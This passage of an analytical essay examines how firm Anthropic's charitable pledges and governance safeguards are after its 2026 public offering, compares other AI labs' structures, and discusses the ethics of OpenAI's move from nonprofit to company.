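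Some of the fall from 12.4 per cent may be due to an error in the early estimate, but dilution would also explain it. Each time Anthropic issues shares to investors or staff, the founders keep the same number of shares but own a smaller percentage of the company. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, the pledged 80 per cent of a 12.4 per cent holding would have been worth $149 billion instead of $112 billion. The pledge still roughly tripled in value because the company's valuation nearly quadrupled.

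If the founders keep all 1.69 billion shares, 80 per cent of them would be worth:

| Price of a share | When | Value of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| About $59 | Last private funding round before the S-1 | $79 billion |
| $83 | Public offering, 18 November 2026 | $112 billion |
| $97.17 | End of the first day's trading | $131 billion |
| $87.64 | 23 November 2026 | $118 billion |
| $41.50 | If the price fell to half the offering price | $56 billion |

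The founders can't sell most of their shares yet because they agreed to a lock-up of up to 365 days, with some shares eligible for release after about 180. It would therefore be unfair to take the lack of large donations so far as a sign of bad faith. But the lock-up doesn't stop them from signing a binding pledge to a named charity, to be paid when the lock-up ends.

Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna have gone further than a pledge. Their spokesperson said they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). They have not disclosed which nonprofit, so the transfer is hard for outsiders to check. If the transfer happened as described, they can't take the shares back.

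### Do rich people keep pledges like this?

The closest comparison is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signatories promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The organisers call the pledge a moral commitment, not a legal contract.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, reviewed the pledge in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). It found that only one living couple among the 57 original American signatories, Laura and John Arnold, had given away enough to meet the promise. Thirty-two of the 57 were still billionaires, and together they had become much richer since 2010. Of 22 American signatories who had died, it judged that eight had kept their pledge.

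These numbers are discouraging, but they are a harsh test of living donors, since the pledge lets them wait until they die. The figure for those who have died is better evidence, and it is only about a third. The main problem for living donors is that their fortunes grow faster than they give them away, and Anthropic's founders could easily face the same problem. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

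Anthropic's founders could also keep their pledge long before any working charity receives money, because they may use private foundations or donor-advised funds (DAFs), and DAFs have no minimum annual payout.

### The employee match

Anthropic's employees have a firmer arrangement than its founders do. In 2022 the company offered in job advertisements to match donated shares three to one, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. Its careers page later listed a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. Anthropic filed the plan documents with its S-1, and Canelakes reports, based on those documents, that longer-serving staff still get the three-to-one match while newer staff get one to one.

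Suppose two employees each have a grant of 100,000 shares and donate as much as Anthropic will match:

| | Terms offered in 2022 | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Employee donates | 50,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Anthropic adds | 150,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Total for charity | 200,000 shares | 50,000 shares |
| Value at $87.64 a share | $17.5 million | $4.4 million |

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation matching. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock at $95 a share and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion, an average match of about 2.3 to one. If every pledge earns one of the two matching rates, roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock gets the higher one. Early employees therefore direct a large part of the money, although the company has hired many more people since.

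Anthropic's promise to match employees' share donations is probably enforceable. An employee can argue that the match was part of her pay, so she earned it by working, which satisfies the exchange test. She can also argue that she gave away her own shares because Anthropic had promised to add to them, which satisfies the reliance test. Anthropic seems to treat the match as a real cost. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that the figures Anthropic gave prospective investors included a large non-cash expense connected with charitable giving.

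The employee's part of the arrangement is less certain until she hands over the shares, which makes it final. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

OpenAI's employees have less freedom to donate shares, because the company is still private and staff can transfer equity only on terms it accepts. OpenAI is not publicly known to offer a donation match on the scale of Anthropic's. The company could once exclude former employees from share sales, and its control over gifts of shares raises much the same concern. Someone who has promised her OpenAI shares to charity can't be sure of keeping the promise until the company allows the transfer, and she may hesitate to criticise it in the meantime. A stock-market listing would remove most of this problem.

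### A charitable fund that the company owns

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company's board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If that baseline is the $83 offering price, as TechCrunch reported, the first increase would come at about $124.50 a share.

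The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic chose this form so that the fund could give in different ways, including direct payments to groups such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

Anthropic describes its fund as roughly analogous to OpenAI's foundation, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). The comparison is reasonable in terms of size, since the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. But the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's company, while Anthropic owns its fund. If OpenAI's directors wanted to spend the Foundation's shares on something uncharitable, an attorney general could stop them. Anthropic has moved the fund's shares into a company it controls,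 so no outside charity has an obvious right to them yet.

This is where Anthropic's main promises stood in late November 2026:

| Promise | What has happened | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80 per cent | Most of the shares are locked up | Revocable |
| Employees' pledged shares | Many staff must wait until spring 2027 | Final once an employee has donated them |
| Anthropic's match | Depends on employees' donations | Probably enforceable |
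| 5 per cent for the Public Benefit Fund | The shares are in a company that Anthropic owns | No outside recipient has a claim |
| Further 2 per cent steps | None yet | The board can decide against them |
| $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits through 2027 | The first $500,000 has gone to four recipients | A pledge to a DAF at a named charity, the San Francisco Foundation |

The smallest of these is the most like a traditional charitable pledge, because it has a named recipient, a fixed sum and an end date. If Anthropic stopped paying, the foundation would have a reasonable case, particularly if it had already promised the money to others.

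### Who votes donated shares?

The founders can give away nearly all their shares and keep control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company belonging to the founders holds a single Class F share, which has no economic value but carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Sataua explains that a founder can help decide how to vote this share as long as he or she keeps at least 2 per cent of the ordinary Class A shares held at the offering. A founder who fulfilled the pledge would still have 20 per cent of them.

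That makes the pledge easier to believe, because keeping it requires the founders to give up money but not power. It also means the charities will gain little say in the company. If the founders gave all their pledged shares to DAFs, the sponsors would own about 7.5 per cent of the company. Class A holders together have 49.9 per cent of the votes, so the sponsors would have about 4 per cent of the votes, or somewhat more because some other shares don't vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, so the sponsors would have no say over most of the board anyway.

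When a founder gives shares to a donor-advised fund (DAF), the fund's sponsor becomes the legal owner and decides how to vote the shares and when to sell them. The founder has no right to direct the votes. Many sponsors sell donated stock soon after they receive it, and the voting rights then pass to the buyer.

Anthropic pays its match in non-voting Class N shares, which generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity therefore seems unable to vote its matching shares, but an unaffiliated investment fund that buys them generally can.

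Employees also get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters. These shares have no economic rights, so an employee can give her wealth away without losing that vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Their influence over the company comes from these special shares, and donating their ordinary shares mostly gives them influence over charities.

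### Do the charities come to depend on the company?

A charity that holds Anthropic shares, or expects to receive some, benefits financially when Anthropic does well. If a nonprofit had expected shares worth $1 million at the end of the first day's trading, they would have been worth about $902,000 two trading days later. It could avoid most of this risk by asking for cash or selling shares as soon as it receives them, but it can't sell shares that donors have only promised.

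Some grant-makers are already preparing for donations from AI wealth. In July, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Moskovitz and Tuna's grant-maker, raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health programmes, to $1 billion. AsiaOne presents this as part of that preparation. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Because this giving is only intended, a charity that hires staff in expectation of it could have to dismiss them after a bad year on the stock market.

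Dependence is a more serious problem for organisations that study or criticise AI companies. A research group that thinks Anthropic should delay a model may know that its largest donors' remaining shares would lose value if Anthropic agreed. The donors might be happy with that, since many of them joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, but the group would have to guess. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies told Gamboa that AI companies can't be responsible for "their own definition of what their altruistic mandate is".

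Her objection applies most strongly to the Public Benefit Fund, where Anthropic chooses the recipients. Thousands of employees advising separate DAFs will disagree, and some will probably support the company's critics. Once a DAF has sold its shares, its ability to fund those critics no longer depends on Anthropic's share price.

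## How have other AI organisations tried to protect early commitments?

Other AI organisations have mostly tried to protect early commitments by giving someone outside management a vote or a veto. It helps to judge such an arrangement by who can block a change that the early backers would oppose, and who can take that power away. At OpenAI before 2019, the board held both powers. Anthropic has divided the power among a trust, its founders and its employees. DeepMind's founders relied on a promise from Google, which bought the company.

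### What Anthropic's first investors received

Anthropic has always been a company, so its early backers bought shares instead of making donations. Several cared a lot about the risks of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has funded AI safety research for many years, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested.

These investors got few special powers. The documents for the 2021 round did provide for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which according to Anthropic would begin electing directors in 2023, so the investors had a promise that people with no financial stake would later choose part of the board. Tallinn reportedly became a board observer, who could attend meetings but not vote. In 2023 Anthropic added a board seat for investors, but only shares bought in that year's round or later carried a vote for it, which excluded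 the shares Tallinn bought in 2021.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he worried about AI, invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. FTX collapsed that November, and its bankruptcy administrators later sold the stake. If the shares had carried votes, the administrators would have been selling influence over Anthropic to raise money for FTX's creditors.

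### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It holds Class T stock, which gives it no share of the profits but lets it elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic set it up as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, and it shares the company's purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic kept this arrangement in its *Form S-1* (2026), and Class T has no expiry date.

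Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They advise the company's leaders, and the company must notify them before certain major steps. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model that the trustees think is too dangerous. The trustees can't forbid the release, but they can replace the four directors they elect, and the new directors could outvote the other three and stop it. This is slower and more drastic than the veto that OpenAI's safety committee has over releases. Staff could also force the board to back down, as they did in 2023 after OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman.

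The trust gained its powers gradually. Anthropic promised in 2023 that it would elect a majority of the board within four years, and the last stage came in November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust then took nearly a year and a half to use its full power:

| Director | Background | On the board |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Head of the software company Confluent | May 2024 to May 2026 |
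| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Since May 2025 |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft | Since February 2026 |
| Vas Narasimhan | Head of the drug company Novartis | Since April 2026 |

loops infers that the trust chose Liddell, since the other seats were accounted for. If so, its choices first became a majority in April 2026, with four directors out of seven. They lost that majority a month later when Kreps resigned, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. Three of the six remaining directors came from the trust, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

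The trust's fourth seat was empty in September, when Anthropic was asking shareholders to give the founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. A body that exists to check management should fill its seats before a decision like that, even though Amodei would presumably have had a conflict of interest on it and nobody has shown that a seventh director would have changed the plan.

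### Who chooses the trustees?

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen new members by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). This is close to how OpenAI's board chooses its successors, except that Anthropic's trustees have less to gain from the company because they own no shares in it. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that they do receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

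Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees in late October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Bernanke joined in July and Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees had served less than six months when Anthropic went public.

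The fifth trustee seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). He had been a trustee since January. There is no sign that he did anything wrong, but a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to annoy the people who would hire him. A rule that trustees must wait a few years before joining the company would mostly solve this.

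The trust has also become less specialised in AI safety. One of the first trustees was Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of the current four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". That may be enough to choose competent directors, but it seems less adequate if the trustees ever have to judge for themselves whether the directors are wrong about a dangerous model.

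### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment and included a way to undo it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees and stockholders could agree to a change. The trustees and directors could also agree to one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

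Before November 2025, one way to reach that supermajority was with 75 per cent of the voting power, excluding some non-voting shares and the trust's own stock, according to Longterm Wiki. The figure then rose to 85 per cent, so holders of a little over 15 per cent of the votes could have saved the trust by withholding their consent.

The 85 per cent rule may not have survived the public offering. In October 2026, loops read Anthropic's amended certificate of incorporation and found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T stock required the trust's own consent. So loops concluded that any override must be in the separate trust agreement, which was not public at the time. But if Mowshowitz has read the S-1 correctly, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

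The difference greatly affects the founders' power to end the trust. If ending it still took 85 per cent of the general shareholder vote, the founders could block the change with their 50.1 per cent, but to pass it they would also need about 70 per cent of the votes of other holders of ordinary voting shares. If they need only the employees' support, they have to persuade people who work for them and whose wealth is mostly in the company.

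Anthropic's employees might refuse. Many of them joined because of the company's mission, and their Class E shares give them a formal vote on some matters, which OpenAI's staff have never had. But OpenAI's employees sided almost unanimously with the chief executive in 2023, partly because they feared the company would collapse. Anthropic's staff could easily have the same fear in a dispute between the founders and four part-time trustees.

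According to a paper covered by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors can end the trust. Investors may well prefer to have this power, and it is useful if trustees turn out to be incompetent. But for someone who backed Anthropic because of its safety promises, it is the weakest part of the design.

### The founders' share

Each founder owned less than 2 per cent of Anthropic by the time it went public. The seven founders' control comes from the Class F share, which they hold through a company. That share always carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues.

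The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Before the offering, preferred shareholders elected one of those three, the investor Yasmin Razavi. Now a majority of the founders can decide all three seats. If the founders can't agree, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

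Joining at the start did not guarantee a place in this group. Ben Mann left OpenAI with the others and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder. But Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that he has no say over the Class F share. The seven founders who have a say can name ranked successors and keep the names confidential, so outsiders can't tell who might inherit one.

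Outside investors have very little power. Amazon held 14.6 per cent of the company after the offering and Google 13.4 per cent, both in shares that carry no general vote. If the founders agree among themselves, they can outvote early investors who hold ordinary voting shares.

Under Delaware's ordinary rules, dropping Anthropic's public benefit purpose would take a board resolution and a majority of the stockholders' votes. The trust's directors could refuse to pass the resolution, and the founders could vote the change down. Anthropic's early commitments are therefore well protected against investors who want more profit, but less so against the founders, who could try to remove the trust with the employees' help. No public record shows the trustees dismissing a director or overruling management, so nobody knows what would happen if they tried.

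### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind, the London laboratory founded in 2010, was also a company from the start, and Tallinn was an early investor and director there too. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The buyout ended the investors' rights as shareholders, so any later protection had to come from what the founders had negotiated.

Before its sale to Google, DeepMind asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use of its technology. In 2019 the magazine *1843* reported that the two companies had signed an agreement before the sale that gave the ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built. On paper, that was a stronger promise than any OpenAI donor received. But Google never published the board's membership, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015 at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, a few months before Musk helped found OpenAI.

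DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to get a separate legal structure. They considered one that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, and left oversight of DeepMind's ethics to a council made up mostly of Google executives.

The founders had little to bargain with by then. Google owned all of DeepMind's shares and paid for its research. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off a £1.1 billion debt. Only the parties to DeepMind's agreement with Google could have gone to court over it, whereas a charity can ask an attorney general to look at a broken promise about its assets.

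The founders could still leave or make themselves valuable to Google. Mustafa Suleyman moved to Google in 2019, left in 2022 and joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business. Demis Hassabis stayed, and in 2023 Google put him in charge of a new unit that combined DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. He probably has more influence over Google's AI than he would have had at an independent DeepMind, but he has it as an executive, and Google can replace him.

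DeepMind's employees have had less success. In May 2024 about 200 of them, roughly 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter asking the company to stop supplying its technology to armed forces and to set up a new body to prevent this in future. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. The *Financial Times* reported that about 300 London employees were trying to join a union that spring. A company can ignore a threat from 5 per cent of its staff much more easily than one from 97 per cent, and Google has many other engineers.

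### Ought, Elicit and xAI

Ought was a small Californian nonprofit that studied how to use AI to help people reason. Open Philanthropy gave it about $3 million in general support between 2018 and 2020. Ought later built Elicit, a tool that finds and summarises scientific papers. In September 2023, Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation with $9 million from investors. Two of Ought's leaders, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, went on to run the new company.

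Ought's transfer of its product to a new company was a much smaller version of what OpenAI did in 2019. Again, donors who had given general support had no veto, and the directors mainly had to get fair value for what they transferred. Investors were willing to put $9 million into the new company, but that amount does not establish how much Ought was owed for the product. The best place for a donor to check is the charity's tax return, which must describe any transfer of more than a quarter of its net assets and give the recipient and the value.

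Public benefit corporation status protects early backers only while the company keeps it. Musk's company xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. In 2025, CNBC found in state records that xAI had given up the status by May 2024 without announcing it. OpenAI was still citing xAI as an example of a public benefit corporation in May 2025. While xAI no longer had the status, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable structure, a much stronger commitment.

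### EleutherAI and irreversible publication

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build open versions of OpenAI's language models. The group had no board, no investors and hardly any money, and relied on companies for computing power. In early 2023 it formed a nonprofit with funding from sponsors including the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face. Connor Leahy, a co-founder, had already left to start his own AI company.

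EleutherAI's volunteers had no formal control over the new nonprofit, but they had less need of it because they had released their main models under the Apache licence, which permanently lets anyone use, change and share the work. If the directors sold everything to a sponsor, they could keep future models secret, but they couldn't take back the ones that thousands of people have already copied.

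A sponsor can still stop paying. Stability AI, which had sponsored EleutherAI, got into serious financial trouble, and its chief executive resigned in March 2024. EleutherAI carried on and released a large new collection of openly licensed text in 2025. Its small budget probably helped, since it had never tried to train models as expensive as OpenAI's.

A laboratory that shares Open Philanthropy's early worry about releasing dangerous breakthroughs can't protect its mission by publishing everything. It needs people with the power to withhold a model, and someone will always be able to replace those people.

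| Organisation | Early backers' formal right | Who can override it | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shares in a company where a trust elects most directors | Probably the founders and employees together | Not publicly |
| DeepMind | An ethics board, promised to the founders at the sale | Google | Yes, and Google kept control |
| Ought | For general-support donors, only the charity's stated purposes | Ought's directors, under the attorney general's supervision | Yes, the product moved to a company in 2023 |
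| xAI | A public benefit purpose | The company's shareholders | Yes, the company dropped it by May 2024 |
| EleutherAI | A permanent licence to released models, open to everyone | Nobody for past releases, the nonprofit's directors for future ones | Partly, when a main sponsor ran into trouble |

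## What is owed to early donors and staff beyond the law?

OpenAI owed its early donors and staff a clear warning before it changed course, and it probably owed some of them compensation, but it did not owe them a veto. The jury's finding that Musk sued too late does not settle what they were owed, because missing a deadline to sue does not mean the promise was kept. Researchers who accepted lower pay because they believed in the nonprofit can have a moral claim even if they never had a legal one.

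### When does an assurance bind?

Philosophers disagree about why people should keep promises. Some point to the social practice of promising, which benefits everyone and which a promise-breaker exploits. Others, including the American moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, see a broken promise as "a direct wrong" to the person it disappoints (Scanlon 1998, *Promising*). Scanlon's account suits OpenAI's case because it applies even if nobody said "I promise".

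The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reproduces Scanlon's Principle F. Suppose a charity's founder deliberately leads a donor to expect that the charity will stay a nonprofit. He knows she wants to be sure of this, tries to assure her, and has good reason to think he has succeeded. Each also understands what the other intends and knows. Under this principle, the founder must keep the charity a nonprofit unless the donor agrees to a change or he has a "special justification".

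The founder can wrong the donor even if she loses nothing. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, explains that she mainly wants the charity to stay a nonprofit, and that her peace of mind is secondary. The founder could easily have avoided the duty by saying that he intended to keep it a nonprofit but might change his mind. OpenAI could have added such a sentence to its launch announcement, although it might have raised less money. Its 2015 certificate did hedge in this way about open source, with "seek to" and "when applicable".

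Someone who creates a false expectation without making a promise still has duties, though weaker ones than a promise would create. According to Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), under Scanlon's other principles he can meet these duties by either warning the other person of her mistake or compensating her for her losses.

The founders' assurances to Musk in September 2017 fall somewhere between a promise and a false impression. Musk had demanded a firm commitment, so they knew he wanted to be sure. Altman and Brockman said they liked the nonprofit structure, without saying what they would do. But Brockman's notes show he knew Musk was drawing the wrong conclusion, so the founders at least had a duty to warn him.

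According to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, Musk testified that he agreed to keep paying once he understood that the "nonprofit open-source" mission continued. He learned otherwise from Altman's draft announcement of March 2019. In the eighteen months between, Musk paid very roughly $5 million in rent. His complaint about these assurances therefore covers much less than the $38 million he gave in total.

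Musk also said he already suspected a trick in 2017, which exposes a problem in Scanlon's theory. If a duty depends on creating an expectation, people with a reputation for breaking promises could escape it because nobody believes them. In *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, Encarnacion (2024) defends Scanlon against other critics but agrees that the theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises. The philosopher David Owens avoids the problem by arguing that a promise gives its recipient authority over what the promisor does, whatever the recipient expects. Owens seems right here, since Musk's distrust of the founders can hardly have reduced what they owed him.

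Changed circumstances only sometimes release people from a promise. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a promise gives a person a reason to do what they promised and a reason to disregard most considerations against it. If the founders promised to keep the organisation a nonprofit, they would not be justified in breaking that promise merely because a company would raise more money. That was predictable in 2015, and the promise was largely meant to stop them from acting on it. They would need a better excuse, for example that keeping the promise would defeat its purpose. They could also have asked to be released, which would not have been hard with only a few large donors to ask.

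### Should past donors decide what a charity does now?

Even a donor with a good claim may not deserve to control a charity indefinitely. Critics call such lasting control the "dead hand". Turgot (1757) made a famous case against it in *Foundation*, an article for the French *Encyclopédie*. He argued that founders can't foresee the effects of their gifts and that the people who later run a charity don't share its founder's enthusiasm. Society's needs also change, he wrote, and Europe was still full of leper hospitals long after leprosy had almost disappeared. He concluded that governments could redirect or abolish old foundations, because "public utility is the supreme law".

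John Stuart Mill (1869) agreed in *Endowments* that the state could change a charity's purpose, but he wanted it to wait for a fixed term of perhaps fifty or a hundred years. Until then, he thought the state should follow the donor's wishes unless they would do "a clear and positive public mischief". He argued that unpopular ideas needed protection from majority opinion, and that nobody could judge an experiment before it was complete.

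OpenAI created its for-profit company three years and three months after its founding. Mill's shorter term would have protected its donors' purposes until 2065. That is far too long for AI, and Mill tied the term to how far ahead people can reasonably see. But OpenAI could still consult its donors in 2019, unlike a charity whose donors have died. Musk, for example, was still paying the rent and could be reached by email.

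Turgot and Mill also thought the state, not a charity's managers, should have the power to change the charity's purpose. Turgot particularly distrusted insiders, and warned that inspectors would "too readily share" in any profitable abuse. OpenAI's own directors rewrote its purpose in 2020. Turgot's argument therefore supports the attorneys general's review of 2024–25 much better than it supports the board's earlier change.

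Turgot recommended voluntary subscriptions in place of permanent foundations, since donors would stop paying if the managers diverted the money. Musk's quarterly gifts worked in much the same way. Turgot did not consider what would happen if investors offered the managers far more than the subscribers did.

Supporters of donors reply that people will give less if charities ignore what they told donors. This may be true, but it is hard to measure, and people give for many reasons. Their stronger argument is that ignoring donors rewards deception. A charity that makes a grand commitment and later drops it can raise more than a rival that admits it may change its mind. To prevent this, a charity only has to keep the commitments it chose to make, not obey a donor's every wish.

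Some critics think rich donors shouldn't have this kind of power at all. Joshua Fitch, a contemporary of Mill, suggested banning gifts for public purposes unless they went through a body under public control. Mill answered that this would give a parliamentary majority a monopoly on doing good, and he welcomed private charities as "healthy rivalry". The political theorist Rob Reich takes a position between them in *Just Giving* (2018). He argues that large-scale philanthropy is a form of private power that the public subsidises through tax deductions but can't hold to account. But he thinks foundations can justify themselves by funding long-term experiments that governments and companies won't attempt.

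An open AI laboratory was a good example of such an experiment in 2015. But Reich's worry applies to Musk's 2017 attempt to get majority control of OpenAI's proposed company. Letting a donor choose a charity's board goes further than keeping a promise to him, because it also gives him power over people who never agreed to it.

### Did the mission require the capital?

OpenAI's best defence is that it gave up part of its original structure to keep a more important commitment. In its strongest form the argument has five steps:

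1. The founders' main aim was for AGI to benefit humanity. Staying a nonprofit and publishing code were only means to that.
2. OpenAI could affect how AGI turned out only if it built leading systems itself.
3. This would cost billions of dollars, which donors would not give.
4. Investors would provide the money in return for a share of the profits.
5. A company under a charity's control would do more for humanity than a charity too poor to compete.

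If all five are true, a donor who cared about humanity should have welcomed the change. According to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, the founders started OpenAI because they thought "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. A charity that ran out of computing power would have left the work to Google and other companies that no charity controlled. Turning investors away could then have defeated the purpose of the promise, even if it kept to the wording.

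The third step is well supported, because the founders expected to need more money for 2018 alone than donors gave in five years. The second is less certain. OpenAI could have worked with very little money, as EleutherAI did when it published useful models, or it could have concentrated on safety research, though either choice would have given it less influence over the most powerful systems.

The first step is the weakest. The founders had agreed that the technology would be "owned by the foundation", which was a commitment about means. People often choose a safeguard because they don't trust anyone, including themselves, to judge later what will serve the goal. If the founders drop the safeguard because they judge that humanity will benefit, they are relying on the kind of judgment it was meant to prevent.

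The need for capital also justifies some changes better than others. The 2019 company was a fairly moderate solution, with capped returns and a charity in control. The December 2024 plan to end that control was not necessary, because OpenAI abandoned it five months later and still raised money. Outsiders can't tell whether removing the caps was necessary, because investors wanted ordinary shares but might have accepted a higher cap.

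OpenAI told its early donors and staff too little. Altman left out important details when he told Musk about the new company. Former employees say he called the nonprofit's oversight "paramount" in late 2020, but by February 2022 he was sharing a plan with Microsoft to end the nonprofit's formal control. He may have changed his mind, but employees who had stayed because of what he said in 2020 had a right to know about the plan.

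Several of the people who judged that OpenAI needed investors, including Brockman, became extremely rich as a result. They may have been right about the need for capital, and they may not have acted out of greed. But people easily persuade themselves that a change is necessary when it will make them rich, so they should ask someone with nothing to gain whether it is. OpenAI's 2019 rule that only directors without a stake could vote on conflicts of interest was a sensible attempt at this, but it didn't give donors or staff a chance to object.

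### Whose complaint counts most?

The public has the most important complaint about what happens to OpenAI's assets, because the charity exists for the public's benefit. The Foundation's stake of nearly $200 billion is only about $25 for each person alive, so most people have much more at stake in whether OpenAI builds AI safely than in whether the Foundation got a fair price.

It is harder to say that OpenAI promised the public anything, because on many accounts a promise needs a recipient who can accept it, and humanity as a whole can't. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Kyle Fruh's view that an oath can bind a person without being owed to anyone in particular. The founders' commitment to humanity resembles an oath of this kind. No donor could release them from it, so Musk's willingness to accept a for-profit in 2017 did not settle what they owed everyone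 else.

Donors and employees have the stronger complaint about being misled, because OpenAI used its assurances to get their money and work. An employee will often have given up more than a donor, since a researcher can't get back the years she spent at OpenAI, while a billionaire can easily afford to give away $1 million.

Musk's commercial motives affect his complaint because his interest in a for-profit he would control makes it less likely that, in the summer of 2017, he was relying on OpenAI to stay a nonprofit. They don't have the same effect after 20 September, when he told the founders he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

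Elon Musk's later ownership of a competitor weakens his standing to criticise Altman and Brockman, but it doesn't change what they told him or whether it was honest. His attempt to put OpenAI's research inside Tesla also leaves him badly placed to accuse others of taking it from the public. Other people can still make that accusation, including the former employees who opposed OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control.

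### A donor and a researcher

Suppose a donor reads OpenAI's launch announcement and gives OpenAI $1 million in 2016 with no conditions. The same year, one of its recruiters tells a researcher that the nonprofit's control makes OpenAI different from Google, so she joins and turns down a job that pays $200,000 a year more. By the time she leaves in early 2019, just before the new company starts offering shares, she has given up $600,000 in pay.

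| | The donor | The researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Promise and reliance | She relied on a general public statement | She relied on an assurance meant to persuade her |
| Donor intent | She left the spending to the board and has no claim to direct it | She gave work, so she has no gift to control |
| Need for capital | A good answer, if the company still serves the charity's purpose | A weaker answer, because the structure was her reason for joining |
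| Whose complaint | Mostly the one she shares with the public | The public's, and one of her own |

The researcher has the better claim, but it is narrower than it looks. The recruiter described how OpenAI worked and may not have said that it would stay that way, though he could easily have warned her that the board might change it. The charity still appoints the company's directors, so OpenAI has formally kept the feature that attracted her. If the recruiter also told her that the mission came before profit, her complaint is stronger, because since 2025 that has been a firm rule only for decisions about safety and security.

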